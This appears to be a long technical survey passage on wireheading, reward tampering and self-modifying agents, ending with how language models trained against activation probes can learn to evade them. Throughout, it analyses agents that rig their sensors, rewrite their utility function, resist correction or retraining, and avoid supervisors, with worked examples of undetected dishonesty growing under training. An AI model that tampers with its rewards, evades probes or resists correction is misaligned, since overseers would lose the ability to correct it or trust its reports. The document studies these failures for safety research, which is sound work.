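Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, find Hibbard's argument convincing for many utility functions but show that it fails for others. They divide the state of the world into an inner state and a function d. The inner state, despite its name, lies mostly outside the agent. For a chess-playing agent, it includes the position on the board. The function d turns the true reward into the reward the agent sees. If the agent's sensors are intact, d leaves every reward unchanged. If the agent has rigged them to report a win, d returns 1 whatever happened on the board.

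Suppose the utility u depends only on the inner state, which we can write as i. If B is the agent's belief about what an action a will lead to, the expected utility is

V(a) = Σ B(i, d | a)·u(i) = Σ B(i | a)·u(i)

where the first sum runs over both i and d, and the second only over i. Since d has dropped out, the agent gains nothing by rigging its sensors. If it wants a winning position on the board, it has to play chess.

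But the agent's sensors are part of the world too, so a utility function defined on states of the world can depend on d. Everitt and Hutter's example is u(s) = d(u′(s)), where s is the whole state and u′ gives the true reward, here 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the agent loses with intact sensors, its utility is −1. If it loses with rigged sensors, its utility is 1. Because its utility depends on what the sensors report, the agent has a reason to make its observations false even if its beliefs are accurate and it knows that it lost and rigged the sensors.

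In a footnote, Everitt and Hutter report that Hibbard told them privately that his functions are "different in spirit" from theirs. They reply that a similar argument against wireheading seems to apply to both kinds. Hibbard's approach does differ in that his designers describe an object in the world and have the agent find it in the learned model, whereas Everitt and Hutter consider utility functions on states in general. However, his averaging formula does not rule out a utility function that refers to the sensors. In his second example, the description "the environment variable that is observed" has to match the variable behind the reading. If it matched the reading itself, the agent could name 1, set its reading to 1, and earn the full reward at every step, compared with 0.875 for honest prediction. The formula therefore protects against self-deception only if the utility function refers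 to the environment rather than to the sensor readings.

This may only need to hold approximately. Everitt and Hutter prove that if rigging the sensors can change the utility by no more than a small amount ε, the agent has at most a weak incentive to rig them. They suggest a utility function that adds up scores for many small patches of the agent's representation of the world. If a million patches count equally and the delusion affects only ten of them, faking those ten can change the total by at most one part in 100,000. They assume that the representation has roughly the same layout as the world, that the designers care about all parts of the world about equally, and that a delusion affects only a small part of the representation. They leave the plausibility of these assumptions to later research.

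The agent itself evaluates the utility function, so the function must take the agent's own representation as its input. This is a practical problem if that representation is the activity of a neural network, because the designers may not know which numbers stand for the chessboard.

### When the model's variables change meaning

Hibbard expects real agents to keep relearning their models, and he notes that even a correct match between description and variable may change when they do. This is a case of what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model. If a new model replaces the old one, a goal defined in the old terms may no longer mean anything. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by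 the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, and it has no obvious way to calculate its utility.

De Blanc's solution is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. A map φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. He chooses φ together with a second map, from old states to new ones, by looking for the pair that lets each model simulate the other most accurately. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect directly. The models should also agree on what the sensors will show.

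He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and discovers that there are five. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or somewhere between. The best map sends each end to the matching end, new cell 2 to old cell 2, and new cell 4 to old cell 3. It splits the middle cell between old cells 2 and 3, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, and this goal survives the change, with a utility of 1 for new cell 5 and 0 for the rest, partly because the agent can see when it has reached the end. If its goal had been to stand in old cell 2, the same map would give new cell 2 a utility of 1 and the middle cell a utility of 0.503, so the agent would also value standing in the middle, about half as much.

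De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and would take too much computation for large ones. Even for the corridor, his search found several competing solutions, and he reported the best of ten runs.

A utility function defined on observations avoids ontological crises, because the possible observations stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because observations are only a proxy for what the designers want, and the agent may manipulate them. Designers who move utility into the model to avoid the delusion box therefore need a way to translate the utility function when the model changes.

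In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) tries to avoid both problems. Kosoy defines a state by everything the agent could observe from it under any course of action, and attaches rewards to these states. The reward then has a meaning in every model, even if the agent does not perceive it at the time. Kosoy proves that for every such reward there is an experiment whose result gives an unbiased estimate of it. The hidden variable in Hibbard's first example would qualify, because the value of r shows up in v one step later if the agent looks.

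A reward that depends on differences no experiment could reveal may be impossible to learn. In Kosoy's example, one hidden state is worth 1 and another 0, but they look identical. One of the agent's two actions always leads to the good state, and the agent can never find out which. However, if an agent observes nothing after its death, the definition requires every outcome after its death to receive the same reward, so a robot bodyguard would get no more credit for dying to save someone than for dying pointlessly. Kosoy also leaves open how to extend a reward written for one model to all the others, and doubts that de Blanc's translation always produces a reward of the required kind.

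More recent work examines which variables a goal can safely refer to. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. It proves that one agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's, whatever that is, only if it meets two conditions. Each part of the observations must be enough to determine the variable, and once the variable is known, the parts must carry no further information about one another. For example, any large chunk of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the gas's temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk don't help predict those of another. If the two agents are replaced by a single agent's old and new models, a goal defined by such a variable would survive the change of model. But many sets of observations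 have no such variable, and the guarantee requires the two models to agree about the observations. They disagree in de Blanc's corridor, where the old model predicts that the agent will get from one end to the other in three moves and the new one predicts four.

Hibbard argues in his book that the agent should keep updating its utility function, because one computed from an imperfect model only approximates what the designers want. This relearning also creates its own incentive problem. The agent may calculate that a future version of itself with a different utility function would do worse by its current one, and it may act to prevent the update. Hibbard first proposes splitting the work between two systems. One observes people and learns a model without acting on the world, and the other acts using a utility function computed from that model. This gives the designers some control over how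 accurate the utility function is when the second system starts to act. But people's values continue to change, so Hibbard concludes that the second system must update its utility function as well.

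## The view that the agent must judge the future by its present standards

Hibbard's agent has to keep relearning its utility function, so it will sometimes compare a future in which its standards have changed with one in which they have not. It could score each future by the standards it would hold then, or both by the standards it holds now. On the third view, the safety of a reward for beliefs depends on this choice. An agent that uses its future standards can gain by making them easier to satisfy. If it uses its present standards, it gains nothing from such a change unless the world changes too.

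The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that an intelligent agent will protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the agent still pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument as theorems and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

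### Whose utility function, and whose policy

In this model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, such as a move in chess. The other chooses the policy or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time. A real agent could not do this much, so a proof that the modeled agent will not misuse this power also covers weaker agents. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and utility k steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ. The maximum total utility is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

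In this model, self-modification means changing the agent's policy, which maps its whole history to its next action. Ordinary learning doesn't count, because an agent that acts differently after more experience may still be following the same policy.

To value an action, the agent imagines what would follow and scores it. Its designers have to decide which utility function does the scoring and which policy acts in the imagined future. Let u_t and π be the agent's present utility function and policy, and let u_{t+1} and π_{t+1} be the ones that the action would install. The three kinds of agent value an action as follows:

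- Hedonistic: Q = E[u_{t+1} + γ·V(π)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[u_t + γ·V(π)]
- Realistic: Q = E[u_t + γ·V(π_{t+1})]

V is the value of everything after the next step. The hedonistic agent scores each later step by the utility function it would have by then, while the ignorant and realistic agents use u_t throughout.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward, which its utility function simply passes on. A bug in the interface also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1", so that every situation counts as perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good chess earns an average of 0.6 per step and that the command does not use up a move. After the switch, all moves are equally good to the agent, so it plays carelessly and earns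 only 0.1 per step by the original function. If γ is 0.9, the three agents value the options like this:

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that acts in it | Value of keeping the function | Value of switching to "return 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present or future | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 6 | 1.5 |

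The realistic agent's total of 1.5 is 0.6 for the present move plus 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 for all the careless moves after it.

Each row illustrates a theorem. By Theorem 14, a hedonistic agent does best by always switching to the utility function "return 1", whatever has happened so far. This function gives every later step a utility of 1, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), which no policy can exceed because no step is worth more than 1. The result also holds if the agent correctly predicts how its future policy will act. The theorem does not determine whether, after switching, the agent would care only about surviving to go on collecting utility or would not care if someone shut it down.

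Theorem 15 concerns two policies that always make the same moves but install different successors at one step. An ignorant agent gives them the same value because it assumes its present policy will make all the later moves, so the choice of successor does not affect the calculation. The agent is therefore indifferent to self-modification and may modify itself by accident. For example, a Mars rover changes its policy if it drives into a rock and damages its computer.

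Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs also acts optimally by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose the policy in use at some step is also optimal, and consider a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so installing this successor has a lower expected value than keeping the first policy. An optimal policy would not choose it, so the next policy is optimal as well.

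The theorem assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's predictions depend on the record of past self-modifications. So the utility function does not have to punish self-modification, and the agent can still make harmless changes to its program.

Hibbard had already proved that a realistic agent has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. The same is true of an ignorant agent, so his result does not distinguish safe agents from unsafe ones. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

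Judging the future by present standards protects the agent's utility function but not its inputs. The realistic chess agent will not switch its utility function to "return 1", but it might still tamper with the program that reports who won. It would then apply its original utility function to a false report. Hibbard's proposal is meant to protect the information that the utility function evaluates.

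### Agents that optimize imperfectly

The proof of Theorem 16 needs an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent's choices are only within some small amount ε of the best. If the agent can modify itself, the loss that it suffers from step t onward can reach

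min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The bound follows from discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t reduces the value at step 1 by only γᵗ⁻¹·δ. The agent tolerates any reduction up to ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹ or the agent's maximum possible loss, whichever is smaller.

Suppose the chess agent has γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. It could install a successor that plays perfectly for 66 steps and then deliberately loses every game. The eventual loss is the full 10, but discounted to the first step it is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, slightly less than 0.01, so the agent accepts it. An agent that could not modify itself, and that stayed within 0.01 of the best possible value after every history, would never reach the point of losing every game.

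Other imperfections do not build up in this way. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in this example, however long it runs. Because it optimizes perfectly, it never installs a successor that looks worse by its own slightly wrong standards. Tětek and colleagues find the same pattern for errors in the agent's beliefs and in its discount rate.

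These are worst cases, and an agent with a small ε need not behave so badly. But every trained network optimizes imperfectly, so real systems may come close to the ideal that Theorem 16 describes without getting its guarantee. The problem is also worse for designers who care about the distant future and added the discount only to make planning easier.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

The 2016 theorems apply to changes in a policy or a utility function, but an internal-state reward can involve other variables, such as a network's activations. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a more general method, causal influence diagrams, which can include such variables. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision, a diamond for the utility that the agent maximizes, and a circle for any other variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first can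 affect the second. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

In the running example of the flattering model, the decision is the choice of policy, which determines both the answers and the activations that produce them. The policy affects the reward along two paths, one through the answer and the user's rating, and the other through the activations and the probe's reading.

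An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X as it would be under decision d] ≠ E[U].

In the term on the left, X takes the value it would have had if the agent had decided d, while everything else stays as the optimal policy makes it. If this swap changes the expected utility, then the agent's utility depends on its influence over X. In the running example, the best policy is the hidden falsehood, which earns 0.85. If we keep the answer but substitute the activations of the detectable falsehood, the reward drops to 0.50. The model therefore has a control incentive on its own activations.

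The path criterion removes the need to calculate this for every case. A diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. If no chain leads from the decision to X, X is the same whatever the agent decides. If no chain leads from X to the utility, changing X cannot change the utility. In both cases, the swap has no effect.

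The criterion can prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. An arrow means that one variable may affect another, but the actual effect could be zero. If λ is 0 in the running example, the reward doesn't depend on the probe, and the swap leaves the reward at the user's rating of 0.9. The incentive is gone, though the same arrows can still be drawn. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for diagrams with a chain, some set of numbers compatible with the diagram produces the incentive. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

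An incentive is also different from an intention. *Agent Incentives* examines whether an optimal policy would do better or worse with more control over a variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if that outcome lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility. Without such a path, the agent can neither have an incentive to control the outcome nor intentionally cause it.

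### Rocks, diamonds and a reward that can change

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues apply the path criterion to a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Two numbers, each either +1 or −1, set the reward for each rock and each diamond in the goal area. They start out wrong, so the agent earns reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. If the agent passes a certain square, the user corrects the numbers. The agent can also flip either number itself by standing on another square.

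| In the goal area | Original reward | Reward after the user's correction | Reward after the agent sets both numbers to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A standard agent maximizes the reward it will actually receive. Its actions can affect that reward by changing the future reward function, so it may have an instrumental goal of tampering with that function (Claim 1 of the paper). In the grid world, the best policy for this agent is to set both numbers to +1 and collect everything.

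In the alternative, current-reward optimization, the agent predicts future states of the world at each step and scores them all with the reward function it has at that step. Later reward functions don't affect this score, so the agent can't raise it by changing them. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial.

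Later reward functions can still affect later actions. An agent that now wants rocks may spend ten steps pushing them into the goal area, receive the user's correction, and spend the next ten pushing them out again. Economists call such reversals time-inconsistent, and the agent can treat them in two ways.

One kind of agent, called the realistic agent in 2016, takes future changes to its goal into account when it plans. Its present action can affect its next reward function, which can affect its next action, and that action can affect the state of the world and therefore its score by present standards. According to Claim 2, the only thing such an agent may want to do to its reward function is preserve it. In the grid world, it avoids both the user and the squares that flip the numbers, and it keeps gathering rocks indefinitely.

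The other kind ignores such changes. It plans as if its present reward function would choose all its later actions, so the path disappears. Claim 3 is that this agent has no instrumental goal of influencing its reward function. In the grid world, it leaves the numbers alone and does not go out of its way to avoid the user. The user corrects the numbers, and the agent then gathers diamonds. But it does not seek the correction, and would have had no reason to go to a far corner if the user had stood there.

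This second agent uses its present utility function and present policy, which is also how the 2016 paper defines the ignorant agent. The ignorant agent's indifference makes it careless about damaging itself but also willing to accept correction.

Claim 2 depends on three assumptions, and Claim 3 on the first two:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent might change it to convince others that it will cooperate with them.
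- The reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent has at the time.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise an agent that plans for changes might alter the function because the user's reaction would tell it something useful.

Some common learning algorithms already ignore later interference. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions may be replaced, for example by a human supervisor. Suppose a robot can take a supervised route or an unsupervised one. On the supervised route, its preferred next action is worth 1, but nine times out of ten the supervisor replaces it with one worth 0.2. The unsupervised route is worth 0.5. Q-learning values a situation by the best available action, as if nobody would interfere, so it values the supervised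 route at 1 and takes it. One version of Sarsa instead learns from the actions that actually take place. It values the supervised route at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so it learns to avoid the supervisor.

Evolution strategies compare whole policies by the total reward they earn. Langlois and Everitt mention a supervisor who inspects a network's hidden activations and lets the agent proceed only if they look acceptable. An algorithm that compares only total reward then has an incentive to find a network whose activations look acceptable, whatever it is computing. Q-learning has no such incentive, but it also does not learn to avoid damaging a robot's motors. The 2021 paper on reward tampering suggests, but does not prove, that these algorithms would differ in the same way when the reward function changes.

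### When the reward reads a belief

So far, the reward in the grid world has depended on the objects' actual positions. Under Hibbard's proposal, it would depend on what the agent believes about them, so the reward function would take the agent's belief state b as an input.

Suppose there is one diamond, which is in the goal area in state 1 and outside it in state 2. The designers look at the predictive model, find that the first number in b is the probability of state 1, and make that number the reward. A new predictive model then replaces the old one. It makes the same forecasts but lists the two probabilities in the opposite order.

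| Where the diamond is | The agent's confidence that it is in the goal area | Old code | Reward | New code | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed into the goal area | 90 percent | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| Pushed away from it | 10 percent | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |

Under the new model, the agent gets more reward by pushing the diamond away, although its beliefs about the diamond have not changed. The meaning of the reward depends on the predictive model as much as on the reward function, so protecting the reward function alone is not enough.

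An agent that scores the future with the predictive model it will have by then is therefore in the same position as the hedonistic chess agent. If it can edit that model, it can leave the diamond where it is and swap the two numbers the model outputs. Better still, it can install a model that always outputs (1, 0), which has the same effect as "return 1".

The solution is again for the agent to imagine future histories, compute the belief state for each with its current predictive model, and apply its current reward function. If it leaves the diamond outside and swaps the code, its current model still computes the belief state (0.1, 0.9) for that history, so it gains no reward from the swap.

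The agent must again either plan for later changes or ignore them, and Claim 8 covers an agent that plans for them. If its reward function is fixed and its predictive model is private, it may have an instrumental goal of preserving the predictive model. Its present action affects its next predictive model, which affects its next action. That action changes the world, and so changes the beliefs that its present model would form and its present score. In the example, the agent can foresee that it will push the diamond away if it gets the new model. By its present reading, that is worth 0.1 per step, compared with 0.9 if it keeps the old model. It therefore has a reason to block the update, even if the new model would forecast better. The designers could remove this reason by updating the reward function at the same time, so that it reads the second number instead of the first.

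Claim 9 covers an agent that ignores later changes. Such an agent has no instrumental goal of influencing its predictive model, provided that four conditions hold:

- The reward function is fixed.
- The predictive model is private. Neither the model nor the belief states it produces affect the world, except through the agent's actions.
- The agent plans as if its present predictive model would guide all its later actions.
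- In those plans, it does not treat its future predictive models as a source of information about the world.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because safety monitoring can violate it. If people monitor a network with a probe and intervene when it raises an alarm, the network's internal states affect the world directly. The diagram then has an arrow from the belief state to the world, so Claim 9 no longer applies. Using the same reading for both reward and safety monitoring can therefore reintroduce the incentive that the planning method removed.

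Even if all four conditions hold, Claim 9 covers only what the agent has reason to do. Further training can change the predictive model without the agent aiming at it, and this agent will not prevent that. If the training swaps the code, the reward reverses, and the agent starts pushing the diamond away. An agent that plans for changes would have guarded against this, but it would have done so by resisting the training. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, identify this gap in a family of methods that remove control incentives. An agent with no incentive to control a variable can still affect it, so these methods are safe only if the protected variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar et al. compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right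 places but survives random fumbling. Earlier methods had relied on stability without stating it, and proving that a system is stable remains an open problem.

A network's internal code is probably not a stable variable, because ordinary training is not designed to keep it the same. Designers could compute the reward from a frozen copy of the network, whose code would not change.

### Reading the belief correctly

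A stable code is useful only if the reward function can interpret it. The two numbers in the table above have known meanings, unlike those in a neural network's belief state. Everitt and colleagues conclude that rewarding beliefs solves the problem of faked observations only if the reward function can accurately infer from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. If the reward function misreads some belief states, the agent may learn to enter them. This is not tampering, so none of the claims rules it out. But the claims do imply that the agent has no reason to scramble its predictive model, so the relation between the world and the code stays fixed long enough for someone to study it, unless training changes it.

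The belief state must also contain the relevant fact. Training a predictive model to forecast observations encourages it to track only things that could show up in a later observation. In one version of the grid world, the agent can cover its view with up to four fake diamonds, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The real positions may therefore become visible again, so a good predictive model keeps track of them, and a reward function can read them. If the fakes were permanent, two worlds that differed only in where the real diamond was could produce the same observations forever. The model could then stop tracking the difference without forecasting any worse, and no reward function could recover it.

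A belief state summarizes the agent's history, so it cannot contain more than the history does. A reward computed from the full history could in principle encourage any task that a reward computed from beliefs could. The belief state has the advantage of being shorter while containing everything the agent uses to plan. This might make reward functions based on beliefs easier to design, but experiments would be needed to find out.

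### What present standards cost

Theorem 16 guarantees good behavior only as judged by the agent's initial utility function. If that function is wrong, the agent has a reason to stop its designers from fixing it, as the agent that gathers rocks indefinitely does. The 2016 paper lists this problem of corrigibility first among the drawbacks of realistic agents.

The second drawback affects agents that are supposed to learn their goals. If learning works by changing the utility function, a realistic agent does better by its present function when it modifies itself to stop learning. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, because trying random actions teaches it more about the world but usually lowers its expected utility.

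*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) finds a related conflict in supervised learning. It considers a system that modifies itself only when it can prove that the change immediately increases its utility. A change can pass this test and still damage the system's ability to learn reliably from data, because reliable learning depends on different conditions. For example, moving to a machine with finite memory can make some learnable problems unlearnable. The paper calls this conflict the "utility-learning tension".

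Agents that ignore future changes avoid these costs, but they don't protect a good reward function or predictive model from accidents. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice to the designers, who must decide whether it is more important for the agent to guard its reward function or for the user to be able to change it. The designers could also treat the two parts differently, so that the agent plans for changes to its reward function but ignores changes to its predictive model. Another option is unriggable learning, in which the agent expects its goal to change but cannot influence the expected result.

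### Training methods built on these ideas

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the path criterion to design a training method for language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action partly because of the rewards that come after it. Their method trains each action only on its own reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. They prove that an agent trained this way has a control incentive on the current state and reward, but not on later ones.

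In one test, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Under the new method, the reward for passing no longer reinforced its choice of tests. The model scored lower on the reward used in ordinary training, but its code did much better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

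The method does not remove the incentive in the running example. The flattering model produces its answer and the activations behind it in the same step, so the training reward still includes the probe's reading.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built current-reward optimization into standard learning algorithms. Their agent has a learned model of the reward and a learned estimate of long-term value. Together these serve as its present standards. The agent treats each new experience as a possible modification of itself:

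1. It checks whether the reward it received differs noticeably from what its reward model predicted. If not, it accepts the experience and trains as usual.
2. If so, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It scores the behavior of both copies by its present standards, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

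The guarantee depends on how accurate the scores are. If every score is within ε of the true value, the agent rejects any experience that would make its behavior worse by more than 2ε. Suppose ε is 0.5, and the true value is 10 for the copy without the experience and 8.5 for the copy with it. The first copy then scores at least 9.5 and the second at most 9.0, so the agent rejects the experience.

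They tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a diamond in the goal area is worth 1 per step and a rock −1, but a switch raises the observed reward for a rock to 10. A standard agent learns to use the switch. The new agent had first trained without the switch, so rocks were bad by its standards. It therefore rejected the experiences that would have taught it otherwise. In all seven tasks it did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

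A simpler agent, which froze its reward model after the initial training and skipped the comparison, did nearly as well. It also matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed where the frozen model contained errors. The comparison is therefore most useful when the agent's first standards are good but not perfect. If those standards are bad, the comparison can make them permanent, because an agent that has already learned to value an exploit will not reject experiences that teach it to exploit more. Without initial training, the new agent did no better than the standard one in a box-moving task.

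One of the grid worlds contains a version of the delusion box. The agent has to water tomatoes, and stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered. Opryshko and colleagues found that the comparison prevented the agent from using the bucket only if the imagined futures tracked the real state of the tomatoes. If the agent imagined what it would see, it rated the bucket highly by its present standards. An agent that judges the future by its present standards therefore still needs a model of the world that stays accurate when the agent tampers with its own observations.

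Another version that was tested compared the agent's behavior before and after each training update, instead of forecasting many updates ahead. It did not reliably prevent the agent from exploiting the reward. The agent's behavior changed only after its value estimates had begun to favor the exploit, and by then the reward model used to judge the change favored it too.

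## The view that the training algorithm decides

The theorems about present and future standards concern agents that compare possible futures and choose the best one, but a language model in training need not compare futures. After each batch of answers, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, and on the fourth view the outcome depends on those adjustments. Two training runs with the same probe and reward formula could end differently if one algorithm strengthens changes in the activations and the other does not.

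### The two terms of the gradient

Let θ stand for all the weights of the network, π_θ(x) for the probability that it produces output x, and h_θ(x) for its activations while it does so. Its average reward is

J(θ) = Σ_x π_θ(x)·R(x, h_θ(x)).

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises J fastest. The weights appear in two places in this formula, so the product rule gives two terms. Since ∇π_θ = π_θ·∇log π_θ, they are

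∇J(θ) = E[R(x, h_θ(x))·∇log π_θ(x)] + E[∇_θ R(x, h_θ(x))].

The expression before the plus sign, the behavior term, makes outputs with a high reward more likely and, because probabilities sum to 1, makes others less likely. The expression after it, the representation term, holds each output fixed and changes the weights so that the activations behind that output receive a higher reward. Schulman, Heess and colleagues derived the same sum for any computation that mixes random and deterministic steps in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015).

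To estimate the behavior term, the algorithm needs only the reward for each sampled output, so the reward could even come from a person who inspects the activations and scores them out of ten. To estimate the representation term, it needs the derivative of the score, which it uses to work out how to change each activation to raise the reward. As Schulman and colleagues note, estimates that use only sampled rewards also tend to be noisier, and the noise often grows with the number of random choices. A long answer involves thousands of these choices.

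The *SliceGPT* theorem shows how different the terms are. A transformer can rotate its activations without changing the probability of any word. If the weights move in such a direction, log π_θ(x) stays the same for every x, so the behavior term has no component in that direction at all. The representation term usually does have one, because the rotation can lower the probe's reading. (This is exact only for plain gradient steps. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the update to each weight separately, which can add some movement in these directions, though it does not aim at a lower reading.)

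### A toy case under three designs

Designers can connect a probe to training in three main ways:

| Design | Whose activations the probe reads | Behavior term | Representation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiating through the probe | The learner's | Kept | Kept |
| Detached reward | The learner's | Kept | Dropped |
| Frozen copy | An earlier version's | Kept | Zero |

With a detached reward, the software treats the probe's score as a constant and passes no gradient back through it. If the probe instead reads a frozen copy of the model, the score depends only on the text, so the representation term is zero.

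Suppose an honest answer earns 0.6 and a dishonest one earns 1 − 0.8p, where p is the probe's reading. At a reading of 1, dishonesty earns 0.2 and honesty wins. At 0.5 they tie, and below 0.5 dishonesty wins. If a fraction q of the answers are dishonest, the average reward is

J = 0.6(1 − q) + q(1 − 0.8p),

and its derivatives are

∂J/∂q = 0.4 − 0.8p and ∂J/∂p = −0.8q.

The derivative with respect to q gives the pressure on behavior, which favors honesty when p is above 0.5. The derivative with respect to p gives the pressure on the reading, which is downward while any dishonest answers remain. Only the design that differentiates through the probe acts on that second pressure. Under the other two designs, q falls toward zero if p starts at 1 and nothing else changes p.

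If the gradient does pass through the probe, p and q fall together. Let k measure how easily the weights move the reading compared with the behavior, and suppose training moves p directly and q through its log-odds. The two equations then have an exact solution, in which

ln(q/(1 − q)) + 1/(1 − q) − (p − 0.5)²/(2k)

stays constant. Only the distance of p from 0.5 matters here. So by the time the reading has dropped from 1 to 0, dishonesty is back at exactly the level where it began, and it grows from there. If half the answers are dishonest at the start and k is 0.1, dishonesty falls to about a third and then returns to a half. If k is 0.02, it falls to about 0.5 percent first, and the round trip takes more than a hundred times as long. Someone who stopped the second run early would conclude that the method worked.

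The toy case assumes that the probe itself never changes. Designers can also refit it to the learner's current activations, which brings p back up before it drops below 0.5. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares the two approaches. Its training method passes a gradient through the probe and penalizes every token whose score is not safely on the harmless side. Models quickly evaded a probe with fixed weights, but refitting the probe after each update substantially reduced harmful answers. (A probe with fixed weights is not the same as a frozen copy, since it still reads a network that is changing.)

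Fel, Kowal and colleagues split the gradient into the same two parts and tried all three designs in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). The original probe lost most of its accuracy only when the gradient passed through its score. They also warn that detaching the score does not freeze the reader, because the learner's activations keep changing between updates.

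### Misconduct that the probe misses

A detached reward still reinforces any misconduct the probe misses. Yudkowsky's warning about optimizing against a detector therefore applies to the behavior term too, and the disagreement is about how quickly the damage occurs.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum post in favor of training on probes, argues that models learn to fool a probe slowly when it is used only to decide which attempts to reinforce. Suppose a model attempts a task 32 times, and an accurate probe finds cheating in 16 of the attempts. Very few of the other 16 contain undetected cheating, so nearly all the behavior that training reinforces is honest. If honesty accounts for 99 percent of the variation in the probe's score and probe failures for 1 percent, and both are about equally easy to learn, honesty should grow much faster. Adding the probe to the loss and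 differentiating through it removes this advantage, because changing one direction in the activations is easier than rebuilding the circuits behind a complex behavior.

The 99-to-1 ratio holds at the start of training, but training changes it. Suppose half the answers are honest, 49.5 percent are dishonest with a reading of 1, and 0.5 percent are dishonest with a reading of 0. Their rewards are 0.6, 0.2 and 1. In an idealized form of policy-gradient training, each kind of answer has a share proportional to its starting share times e^(R·t), where t is the amount of training:

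| Training, t | Honest | Dishonest, detected | Dishonest, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 8 | 78% | 3% | 19% |
| 12 | 45% | 0.4% | 55% |
| 16 | 14% | 0.02% | 86% |

Honesty peaks at about 83 percent near t = 6, but the number of alarms falls throughout. A designer who watched only the alarms would think the model was still improving at t = 16.

Many training methods also penalize the model for moving away from its starting behavior. They subtract from the reward β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer a share proportional to its starting share times e^(R/β), which is the same formula with 1/β in place of t. The rows of the table therefore also show where such training would settle. With β at 0.25, it would settle at the second row. Further training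 would not make missed dishonesty more common, but 16 percent of the answers would remain detectably dishonest. Missed dishonesty would overtake honesty only if β were below 0.4/ln 100, or about 0.087.

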